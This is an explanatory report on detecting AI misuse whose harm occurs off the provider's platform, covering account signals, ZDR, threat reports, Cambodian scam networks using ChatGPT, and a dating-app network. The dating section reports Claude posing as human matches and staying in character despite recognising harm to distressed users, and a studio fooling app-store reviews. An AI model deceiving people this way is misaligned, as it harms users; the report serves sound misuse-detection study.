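# Detecting AI misuse when the harmful step happens off the provider's platform

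## What a model provider can and cannot see

Misuse detection means finding people who use an AI model for fraud, covert propaganda or other purposes forbidden by the company that runs the model, known as the provider. Every request to the model passes through the provider's own servers. But the resulting text does little harm until someone sends or publishes it, usually on a messaging service, social network or telephone line that the provider does not run. Because of this step, called off-platform delivery, the provider can see the text but has little or no view of its effects.

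In an invented case, a fraudster buys a list of Polish phone numbers and picks a real logistics firm to impersonate. He asks a chatbot for a short, friendly message from a recruiter offering part-time work at home. He pastes the result into a messaging app and sends it to three hundred people. The app uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the service that carries it. One woman answers and, after four days of chat, transfers €600 as a deposit on a work laptop that never arrives.

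The fraud has four stages: preparation (choosing the firm and buying the numbers), generation (the chatbot's drafting), delivery (on the messaging app) and harm (the lost €600).

### Who can observe each stage

The provider sees generation most clearly, because both the request and the answer run through its machines. It sees preparation only if the fraudster uses the model for that too. For example, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations (deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them) whose organisers used Anthropic's Claude models to plan campaigns and choose targets as well as to write.

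The fraudster often reaches the provider's model through another firm's product. Suppose he uses a writing assistant for job adverts that a firm built on the provider's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its output. That firm is an API customer, and the fraudster is its end user. The API customer has his login and can probably read what he typed, but the provider may know only who the API customer is.

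Only the fraudster sees all four stages. The messaging service that delivers the message can notice that a new account has written to three hundred strangers in an afternoon, but it cannot read the message unless a recipient reports it. A social network can read what people post there, though not the prompts behind the posts. The bank sees a payment that its own customer authorised, without the conversation that led to it. The victim sees the message and the loss, but has no good way of telling that a model wrote the message or whose model it was.

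A provider sees part of the later stages when the fraudster brings material back, for instance by pasting in the victim's reply and asking how to answer it, but it may not learn much from this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a real recruitment fraud much like the invented one. Its operators posed as hiring managers, mainly to job seekers in Eastern Europe, and asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English to sound like a native speaker's. Anthropic could describe the editing in detail but had not confirmed that the scam deceived any applicants.

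### The signals a provider may hold

What a provider holds on a given user is a mixture of content and usage metadata, meaning facts about use other than its content: who pays, from where, when and how much. In full, the possible signals are these:

- Prompts and outputs. The provider's ability to read them, at the time or later, is its content visibility.
- The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that an API customer gives the model before any conversation begins. An instruction to pose as a named bank's fraud department may reveal more than any message written under it.
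- Account and payment data, such as a name, an email address, a phone number and a card.
- The network address, which gives a rough location, and often some details of the device.
- The timing of requests.
- Their volume.
- An end-user identifier, if an API customer passes one on.

When a person uses the provider's own chatbot, the provider gets most of this information through the account. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* for consumers, the company collects contact and payment details, prompts and outputs, network address, device type and times of access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also logs the network address and the date and time of each request.

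None of these signals proves who someone is. Anthropic found influence operators reaching Claude through virtual private networks, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. In a series of data thefts, one attacker spent roughly three weeks using an API key stolen from a target company. The account details behind a stolen key may be accurate, but they identify the key's owner rather than the attacker.

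Providers mainly use end-user identifiers to address the blind spot that an API customer creates. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that API customers attach a "safety identifier" to their requests. This is a string that stays the same for each end user, and OpenAI suggests making it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that hides the original. OpenAI can then tell that one person sent forty suspicious requests without learning that person's name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives customers a reason to use the identifiers. OpenAI can block one identifier without affecting the customer's other users, whereas the whole organisation may lose access after repeated violations.

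Anthropic has a similar field. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API call, describes an optional user ID that the company may use to help detect abuse, and tells API customers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a newer feature, still in beta, that lets an API customer register each party it serves and state whether that party is an individual using its product or a company to which it resells access to Claude. The customer can also add a country, a sign-up date and a hashed email address. All of these details are optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company does not verify them.

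The provider therefore relies on API customers to send user identifiers and get them right. An honest company that makes a writing assistant has good reason to do this, because otherwise one user's misuse could make every user lose the service. But a fraudster who opens his own API account can leave the field empty or invent a new user for each request.

### How the view narrows with the access route

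A fraudster could reach a model in several ways, and each leaves the provider with different signals. He could use the provider's own app. He could go through an API customer whose requests the provider logs, or through one with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. He could buy access from a reseller relay, an intermediary that passes many people's requests to a model through its own accounts. Or he could download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and run it on his own machine.

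| Access route | Prompts and outputs | Account and payment data | Network address, timing, volume | Identity of the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Stored with the account | The user's | The user's | The account holder, if the details are true |
| API with stored logs | Stored for a limited time, with the system prompt | The API customer's | Usually those of the API customer's servers | Unknown without an identifier |
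| API under ZDR | Open to automated checks in passing; not stored, with exceptions such as flagged content | The API customer's | Usually those of the API customer's servers | Unknown without an identifier |
| Reseller relay | As for the account the relay uses, with many people's requests mixed | The relay operator's, possibly false | The relay's, pooled across its users | Unknown |
| Model the actor runs | None | None | None | None |

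Providers lose different signals depending on how the model is accessed. With an ordinary API account, the provider loses the direct knowledge of the person that it has in the app, but it can still access the text. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps logs for up to 30 days that may contain prompts, outputs and classifier results. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider no longer stores the text but still has account, billing and usage records.

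A provider can still check a ZDR customer's request while answering it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR contracts and, according to its *API and data retention*, may also keep conversations that its automated systems flag. But ZDR makes it harder to compare interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. In the invented fraud, one friendly note from a recruiter is unremarkable, but the same note under the names of forty different firms would stand out, and a system that keeps no record of earlier notes cannot detect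 the repetition. Both companies have announced systems that would search across interactions automatically while the customer keeps control of the stored text.

A relay also damages the evidence by mixing different users' activity together. Anthropic investigated one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The volume and timing of messages on such an account reflect many people's use, which may hide a pattern that would stand out in one person's. Lawful intermediaries can produce the same effect by accident. OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models, warns developers that requests without a user identifier all share a single identity when they reach the provider. One end user's violation can then lead to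 a block that affects the developer's entire account.

### How a case comes to light

Many cases begin with a classifier, an automated model that scores prompts or outputs for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic runs classifiers on users' prompts and Claude's answers, before or after the answer is sent. OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. When an organisation repeatedly reaches a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off access.

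This works best when the request itself is alarming. OpenAI currently names biology and chemistry as the fields in which it may block an individual identifier. The hypothetical fraudster's request isn't alarming, because real recruiters ask for the same message. Honest requests far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a fairly accurate classifier would flag mostly innocent people.

Links between accounts can provide evidence that the text lacks. If ten accounts share a payment card or an unusual system prompt, an investigator may treat them as an account cluster, meaning a set of accounts that appear to have one operator. A flag on one account then makes the others suspect. Anthropic traced logins on the relay account with a dozen customers to proxies that a banned "account farm" had also used. Proxies are intermediary servers that hide a user's own address. Evidence may also come from outside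 the provider's systems. Investigators connected about 70 news websites, each posing as an independent local newsroom, to one Claude account because all the sites ran on the same hosting setup.

Somebody then has to work out what the activity is for. Anthropic describes its investigators as a safety net for harm that its standard automated detection misses. They use tools such as Clio and hierarchical summarisation to find patterns in large volumes of conversation. Their work can matter even when a classifier has already blocked a request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus. Staff investigated further, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute, and found a platform behind the requests that served dozens of life scientists.

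Other cases start with an outside tip, and the provider works back from the delivered content to the account that generated it. Anthropic first learned of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to an account whose user was producing daily material for a radio station in Bangui, the capital. Such a tip helps only if the provider still has records to compare it with. When default logs last up to 30 days, a provider that receives a report about an API customer in the third month after the text was generated may have billing records but no text.

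When the investigators are satisfied, the provider bans the accounts. It may also share indicators, such as domain names or network addresses, that other companies can use to recognise the operation.

### What an upstream position is worth

Anthropic argues that a model provider has an advantage over a social network in detecting influence operations. A social network usually finds an operation when its posts are already circulating, while a model provider may catch it when its organisers are still putting it together, before it has an audience. Anthropic adds that it loses visibility once an operation goes live and then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports.

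An operation may already be reaching the public when the provider bans it. The 70 fake newsrooms had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic still describes the disruption as early, meaning that the articles had few real readers. The Bangui operation was already broadcasting daily on 98.9 FM. It is also hard to know whether a ban is the reason an operation's audience stayed small. Most of the influence content that Anthropic discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and some of those operations would presumably have kept failing to attract an audience without a ban.

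Fraud probably gives a provider less time to act than propaganda does. A propagandist needs weeks or months to gather readers, and his accounts keep producing evidence during that time. The hypothetical fraudster needed only one message to the model and one reply. He could have sent the text to his target within a minute of receiving it, before even a fast investigation would have begun.

### Threat reports as evidence

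Much of the public evidence on such cases comes from threat reports, in which a provider describes operations it has found, how the people behind them used its models, and how it responded. OpenAI has published them since early 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. They contain details that nobody outside the company could have gathered without the prompts. But each report covers only one company's part of the events. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and that some actors use different AI models at different points in their work.

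These reports cover only operations that somebody caught. They omit operators who wrote carefully, changed accounts often and were never reported, so they may well overrepresent careless ones. The company also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked its 2025 cases because they illustrated emerging trends, and it introduces its 2026 cases with the warning that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. The number of published cases involving fraud or propaganda is therefore very weak evidence of how common either one is.

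Threat reports don't give readers enough information to calculate a detection rate, the share of operations that a provider catches, because they include some of the operations caught and none of those missed. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations, but it doesn't show whether there were ten on the platform in those months or a thousand. In the nearest thing to a systematic count, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could cover only activity that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions.

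The same gap affects claims that favour the company. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), none of its 2026 misuse cases involved its most capable classes of model. The reason might be stronger safeguards on those models, less use of them, or misuse that nobody noticed.

A provider usually has first-hand evidence of what someone asked its model to do, so that part of a case report deserves a good deal of trust. Claims about delivery and harm need more caution, as the companies often acknowledge. For three of the four cases in its 2025 report, Anthropic notes that it had not confirmed successful deployment. In a 2026 case, the operators of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia used Claude to build dashboards that counted views and likes. The dashboards showed figures in the millions for one senior official's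 account, but these came from the operators' own software and Anthropic could not verify them.

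## Cambodian scam networks that reached victims on WhatsApp and Telegram

In 2026 WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, gave OpenAI a lead about a scam operation in Cambodia, and OpenAI's investigators followed the lead to a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, places the users in or around Poipet, a town on the Thai border. The town has a reputation for scam compounds, where criminal groups house workers, some of them captives, who defraud strangers online. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Poipet and the rest of northern Cambodia produced more scams on Meta's platforms at the start of 2025 than anywhere else in the region.

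### What the Poipet network did with ChatGPT

The network ran several frauds at once. Some operators posed as romantic interests and chatted with victims for a long time before recommending an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling sites offering bonuses, or as police officers demanding fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to develop these personas, write and translate messages, and make images of forged documents, including passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases.

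The scam networks also used OpenAI's models to run their workplaces. OpenAI found records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, along with translated discussions of visas and work permits. It also found adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any one person's circumstances, but some of the people whose accounts it banned may have been working under coercion.

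This paperwork probably made the case easier to judge, because an affectionate message that might seem honest on its own looks suspicious when the same network is forging police notices and recording its staff's debts.

OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to make it harder for the same people to return, but it does not describe those steps. It shared indicators with industry partners and "relevant authorities" without naming the recipients or listing what it sent. It also doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained, so outsiders can't tell what made the handover work.

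### Why OpenAI could read parts of private chats

End-to-end encryption prevented WhatsApp from reading these conversations, but OpenAI could read parts of them because the scammers copied them into ChatGPT, mostly for translation. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes how operators in an earlier Cambodian case pasted in a target's message to get it in Chinese, then pasted in a Chinese reply to get it in English, Spanish, Swahili or another language. Each round gave OpenAI both sides of the exchange.

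OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes operators who gave the model not only the chat but also a persona's name, education, job and hobbies so that it could answer in character. These biographies typically mentioned that the persona dabbled in online investment, so an investigator reading one could guess that a conversation about golf would turn to investing.

The provider's view of these scams has large gaps, partly because it cannot see messages that nobody pasted into its models. In the "Wrong Number" case, the first WhatsApp messages to people who responded did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine messages that would have suited every conversation, and a scammer does not need a model to reuse a script. Operators in the romance-baiting case discussed transfers of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone made them. Pasted messages also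 do not normally include the target's phone number or account name, so the provider may learn about a victim's hopes and savings but be unable to identify the person to warn.

OpenAI investigators twice saw part of a scam's off-platform activity by chance. The "Wrong Number" scammers texted what seemed to be random British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an investigator. Another investigator received a similar message from a different operation, described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), and then saw its WhatsApp group. Anyone who joined found what looked like half a dozen people discussing investments with varying degrees of confidence, but the scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. ChatGPT's logs alone would have shown the script but not where it was sent.

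Recipients also paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they are scams. OpenAI saw this with every operation in its October 2025 report, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. That estimate depends on how much scam use OpenAI recognises, so the true ratio may be lower. When recipients ask these questions, the provider sees delivered messages that it would otherwise rarely see.

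### What WhatsApp can detect without reading messages

WhatsApp's evidence is mostly about how accounts behave. The fullest public description of it is an old white paper on bulk messaging, WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), which divides detection into three points in an account's life.

When someone registers an account, WhatsApp has their phone number, network address and information about their mobile carrier. It checks whether somebody recently abused a similar number, or whether the same computer network has a history of suspicious sign-ups. About a fifth of its bans at the time happened at registration, before the account had sent anything.

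Once an account is active, WhatsApp can measure how fast it sends messages and creates groups. The white paper's clearest example is an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. Another sign is a missing "typing" notice, which normally appears while a person writes but which spam software may not imitate. Other patterns are ambiguous. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have it in their contacts could belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new number, so WhatsApp also considers how suspicious the registration was.

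Recipients can also block and report senders. When a user reports a sender or group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages from that sender or group, their ID, and the time and type of each message, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. People can abuse this tool by organising false reports against an enemy. WhatsApp therefore gives more weight to reports about the first message from an unknown number, and scams often begin with such a message.

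In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning over two million accounts a month, more than 75% of them without a recent user report. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* now puts the figure at tens of millions a month. Both figures cover bans for all kinds of abuse and don't show how many scam accounts survive.

The methods seem better suited to bulk senders than to romance scammers. A scammer who spends weeks chatting with ten people types by hand and gets replies, like an ordinary user. He may still be detected through a phone number from a suspicious batch or a network that banned accounts have used. Reports are less likely to help in time, because a victim who believes in the relationship has no reason to make one. Meta faced a similar problem on Facebook, where a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. Meta's *H2 2026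 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) notes that people often took the posts for ordinary junk and so may never have reported them.

A newer WhatsApp feature, Scam Alert, examines message text on the user's own phone. Meta (2026) announced a limited test of it in August. A small model, trained on patterns from scams that users reported, checks messages from people outside the user's contacts and displays a warning if one looks like a scam. Unless a user chooses to send messages to WhatsApp, the company receives only anonymous, approximate totals of warnings and of how users responded. The feature may protect people directly and prompt more reports, but it doesn't let WhatsApp search private chats for a scam network.

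Early bans also limit what investigators can learn. Meta disables most scam-syndicate accounts on Facebook and Instagram before they contact anyone, so it often can't tell which scam the operators intended or whom they meant to target. A model provider, by contrast, can see the pitch but not its delivery.

In August 2025, Meta reported in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI had disrupted scams from a centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. They soon moved anyone who answered to Telegram and assigned them the task of liking TikTok videos. After showing targets their supposed earnings, the scammers asked for a deposit in cryptocurrency. The scams also included a pyramid scheme involving rented scooters. That scheme and the route from text message to WhatsApp to Telegram both match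 OpenAI's "Wrong Number" case.

Meta argues that scammers deliberately move people between services to limit what each service can see. In the same post, it announced that WhatsApp had banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That total covers all such centres, and Meta gives no separate figure for the joint case.

### Date Bait and False Witness, step by step

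OpenAI divides a typical scam into three steps. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" stirs up an emotion such as desire or fear, and the "sting" extracts the money. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, applies these steps to two operations that it traces to Cambodia.

An operation OpenAI named "Date Bait" targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for an invented dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis", and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, automated replies and human operators offered them membership of fake dating platforms. A "mentor" then set them a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment for things such as a VIP card or a hotel deposit. The scammers called the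 last and largest payment the "kill". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave every target a "kill value", the amount they hoped to take at the end.

"False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They promised to recover the lost money and to charge nothing until they succeeded, then demanded a 15% "service fee", a deposit or a consultation charge in advance. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and to write confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. They used it most often to translate messages to and from targets on private messaging apps.

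| Step | Visible in Date Bait | Visible in False Witness | Hidden, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Advert text and the fake club's logo | Social media posts and first messages from the "law firms" | How many people saw them and ignored them |
| Zing | Automated chat, and messages that operators pasted in | Translated chat and forged credentials | Anything the operators wrote without the model |
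| Sting | Payment demands and kill values | Fee demands and payment instructions | Whether the money arrived |

In Date Bait, OpenAI banned one API customer that was part of the scam, as well as the ChatGPT accounts. Automation may have let OpenAI see more of the conversations. A person using ChatGPT by hand chooses which messages to paste, but an automated receptionist normally has to send each incoming message to the model to get an answer, so the provider receives the target's side of the chat. OpenAI doesn't explain how it connected the API customer to the other accounts. One possible clue is that the scammers had asked ChatGPT how to integrate OpenAI's API.

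The daily reports also contained each victim's identity, which pasted chats usually lack. OpenAI does not say whether it or anyone else contacted the victims.

In False Witness, investigators could check much of the scammers' story on the public web. They found no evidence of state bar licences for the firms, and some of the street addresses did not appear to exist. The same "attorneys" appeared at several firms. On a website imitating the FBI's complaint centre, the button for filing a complaint opened a Telegram account. A fake law firm has to be findable to attract clients, which makes it easier to investigate than a romantic persona in a private chat.

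There was much less evidence in a third case from the same report, "Silver Lining Playbook". The users of a small set of accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails offered well-paid consulting work for a supposed Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting, and proposed a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. The users wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. They also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI thought this might be an attempt to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service.

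OpenAI could see the accounts using ChatGPT to write the ping, but it could not determine whether anyone sent the emails or answered them. It found no evidence of a reply in the accounts' use of ChatGPT, but this is only weak evidence that the emails failed. The scammers in Cambodia revealed their targets' answers because they needed them translated, whereas someone who reads English well enough could have handled replies without ChatGPT.

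### How far to trust the impact figures

In both Date Bait and False Witness, OpenAI warns that its evidence of impact comes mainly from what the scammers typed. For Date Bait, their inputs suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Yet OpenAI opens the same case study by saying that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". This is a stronger claim, because victims have lost money and not just talked to the scammers, and the published evidence doesn't show how OpenAI got from targets to victims.

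One of the dollar figures also looks wrong. The case study reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a Date Bait victim and converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200.

The scammers' own numbers could be too high or too low. A worker who faces fines has a motive to exaggerate his progress to a supervisor, and a kill value is only a forecast of what a target might pay. But the numbers could also be too low, because OpenAI would miss any victim whose conversation never passed through its models. The estimate of "hundreds of targets" in the Poipet case is similarly uncertain, since OpenAI drew it from the scammers' communications and could not confirm the individual losses they mentioned.

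Messages from victims are better evidence. In the "Wrong Number" case, supposed employees demanded refunds. OpenAI took these demands, together with reports from outside its platform, as a sign that at least some of them had paid. The scammers had little reason to invent the complaints. In the romance-baiting conversations, some targets recognised the scam or told the operator to leave them alone, so a count of conversations would greatly overstate the number of victims.

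Outside sources can confirm that a scheme is real, but they rarely show how much money it took in total. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm published warnings about False Witness. Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing' at Asia fraud compound* (2025) draws on an interview with Duncan Okindo, who spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. His account supports, independently of OpenAI's logs, the claim that such compounds use ChatGPT, but one worker could not know what a whole operation earned. The most useful figures would probably come from banks, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges, which can see the transfers.

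### What a messaging service and a model provider can share

In the joint case of 2025, the text message that ChatGPT wrote contained a link to a WhatsApp chat. A provider that shares only a link like this gives WhatsApp a specific account to examine, without sending the victim's words. WhatsApp could in turn share a scammer's phone number or the wording of a message that a recipient had reported, and the provider could search for it in any records it still had. The companies have not published the leads they exchanged, so these are only possibilities.

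Meta has said more about leads from other partners. A centre that coordinates work on fraud against older Americans gave Meta email addresses, which Meta traced to a network of over 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. Most of the activity there was preparation for fraud elsewhere, so the accounts alone might not have seemed worth investigating. Another partner reported some advertising accounts, which led Meta to more than 10,000 accounts and other assets in a benefits scam. Meta says it exchanges such information with more than 95 partners.

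WhatsApp cannot share messages that it cannot read because of encryption, and the law sets further limits. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids public messaging services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of messages, with exceptions such as the consent of the sender or recipient. It gives services more freedom to share account records with other companies than with the government. European data protection law also covers phone numbers and network addresses that can identify a person, although it recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process such data. These rules allow some sharing of indicators, but sharing whole conversations is much harder to justify.

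The chats that scammers paste into ChatGPT create a privacy problem for OpenAI, because they contain intimate messages from people who may never have used ChatGPT and do not know that OpenAI has their words. Even records without message text can be sensitive. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* argues that WhatsApp's unencrypted records can reveal a lot about a user's activity, and criticises the company for playing down how much it shares with law enforcement. If a model provider shared a mistaken lead with another company, both would suspect an innocent person.

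On 16 March 2026 eleven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud. According to Courington's *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (2026), they will share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes the accord as voluntary. Telegram did not sign, although Date Bait sent its targets there and False Witness also used the platform.

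### Whether the networks come back

Scam centres often try to restart after a ban, changing some of their methods to avoid detection. When WhatsApp banned one Cambodian operation's "investment groups", the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. The ban had removed the groups, but the scammers could still contact some of the people in them, and an OpenAI investigator was among those who received this message.

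Scammers may also have replacement accounts ready. In 2026 Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It believes someone was storing them so they would look older and more trustworthy when scammers used them. Losing a few accounts matters little to a group with access to such a stock. A ban by a model provider may be more inconvenient if the group's staff depend on the model for translation, but they can try to open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

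Larger disruptions have tended to move scam centres. After fighting broke out on the border between Cambodia and Thailand in July 2025, Meta saw scam volumes from northern Cambodia begin to fall while centres in the south grew, especially near the Vietnamese border. The region around Poipet nonetheless remained a prolific source of scams. In May 2026 Meta worked with the US Justice Department, Thai police and other companies against scam compounds. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze over $3 million, and the police arrested 63 people. Meta still assesses that disruption usually displaces such groups and rarely eliminates them. OpenAI has not said whether the Poipet network tried to return.

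## A dating-app network whose deception no single conversation showed

OpenAI saw only the parts of their chats that the Cambodian scammers pasted into ChatGPT. In a case from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude took part in whole conversations with the people it was deceiving, and the text still looked harmless. A China-based app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States, and then to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and lists DORA, LUMA and KIRA among the apps.

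### How the apps worked

Users swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people. Matching and chatting used up a quota, which users refilled by buying in-app coins. Because the app itself charged users, the personas never had to ask for money and could chat about any subject. The Cambodian romance scammers, by contrast, eventually had to bring up an investment in the chat.

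In the system prompt, the studio told Claude never to disclose that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The studio's servers invented likes and profile visitors, and supplied pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available. They also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

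The real people were gig workers, recruited by invitation. They did what Claude could not, appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. In their text chats, a weaker model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The chosen reply overrode any that Claude was preparing at the same moment, which suggests that Claude sometimes answered for the real people too. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow-back.

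Customers of dating sites that charge for each interaction have made similar complaints about human-run profiles. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) interviewed a woman in Cyprus who spent, by her own account, $61,141 on the site AmoLatina, chatting with three men who never agreed to a live video call. When she raised doubts, the site sent her pre-recorded videos of them. The Social Discovery Group, which operates the site, denies employing models or chat operators. Anthropic reports no loss figures for GTG-15001, and the Cypriot case shows only how much a lonely person can spend on a site that charges by the message.

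### Whether the traffic would have stood out

Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or about 169,000 a day. That averages at most 94 messages per person, or fewer than seven a day, and about 500 per persona, or 36 a day.

A lawful companion app could easily produce the same figures. Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, had 11 million monthly users (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). If each user exchanged one message a month, Talkie would handle more than twice the dating network's daily traffic. The comparison is only about size, since Apple removed Talkie in November over reports that its characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children. Seven messages a day is modest for someone who enjoys talking to a fictional partner. One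 persona for every five users is not strange either, since a companion app may offer many characters.

The mix of three AI profiles to one human would have been much stronger evidence of deception, because an openly artificial service has no reason to hide real people among its characters. But Anthropic could not have counted the human profiles from the persona chats, since another company's model wrote the workers' suggested replies. It may have learned the ratio from the studio's programming work, because the studio built the apps with Claude and Anthropic cites developer documentation when it describes how the apps evaded review.

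The 25,000 people are those who chatted, and some of them may never have bought a coin. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, points out that Anthropic did not publish the users' ages or sex, the sums they lost, the studio's name or whether anyone had gone to the police. The figures establish that the deception was large, but not how many people lost money.

### What the conversations left out

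Anthropic's main finding is that the system prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion product, and that no single exchange showed the deception or the charging. An instruction never to mention being an AI can have an innocent use. The company behind the companion chatbot Replika made Blush, a dating simulator, to help people get over their nerves about meeting someone new (Document Journal, 2023). A Blush user knows that the date is a program and may prefer not to be reminded every few minutes. The same instruction and flirtatious reply become fraudulent when the user has paid to meet a person.

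Four facts together make up the fraud, and the studio was the only party that held them all.

| Fact | Who held it besides the studio | What the persona chats gave Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The apps promised human matches | Users and anyone else who saw the advertising | Nothing |
| Users paid to keep chatting | Users, and the app stores or outside processors that took the payments | Nothing |
| The user believed the match was human | The user | Occasional hints |
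| Claude was writing the replies | Anthropic | Full knowledge |

Those hints deserve more weight than Anthropic's summary gives them. Some users had begun to suspect a bot, and some presumably said so in the chat. A single accusation is weak evidence of deception, because people on companion apps tease their characters too. But it would be odd for hundreds of users to argue seriously that they had caught a bot if the service had told everyone it was artificial. The studio was already collecting this signal for its own purposes. To do the same, Anthropic would first have had to recognise that many separate accounts were serving one product.

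Anthropic also found that Claude identified harm in its reasoning in a small number of the sampled exchanges, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in character anyway, as it did in effectively all of the sample. An automated monitor of that reasoning could have flagged these cases for human review. It would also have flagged distressed users of honest companion apps, so an alert would have been better evidence that a user was vulnerable than that an app was fraudulent. Even without fraud, a vulnerable user might have needed Claude to break character.

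### How the studio divided the work

The studio divided the work among models from three AI companies. Claude held the conversations. A small model from another provider wrote the gig workers' suggested replies, scored faces for attractiveness, and moderated photos and voice recordings. A third model edited images for the avatars. Anthropic does not name the other two companies.

None of these jobs is suspicious in itself. An image company sees a request to retouch a portrait, which honest daters often make. Suggested replies look innocent for the same reason. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the most common use of AI in dating is to have chatbots draft messages to possible matches and interpret the answers. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be harmless or abusive depending on context. GTG-15001's requests fall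 in this zone, and they were harder to judge because three providers each had a different part of the context.

Apple and Google were better placed to see the whole product, and the studio worked to mislead them. It designed an interface that appeared only while a store was reviewing an app. It also varied the apps' internal code so that the stores' similarity checks would not link them. An in-app browser sent payments to outside processors, and the studio could switch this off from its own servers during a review. Reviewers could therefore approve an app that behaved differently after the review.

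### How Anthropic disrupted the accounts

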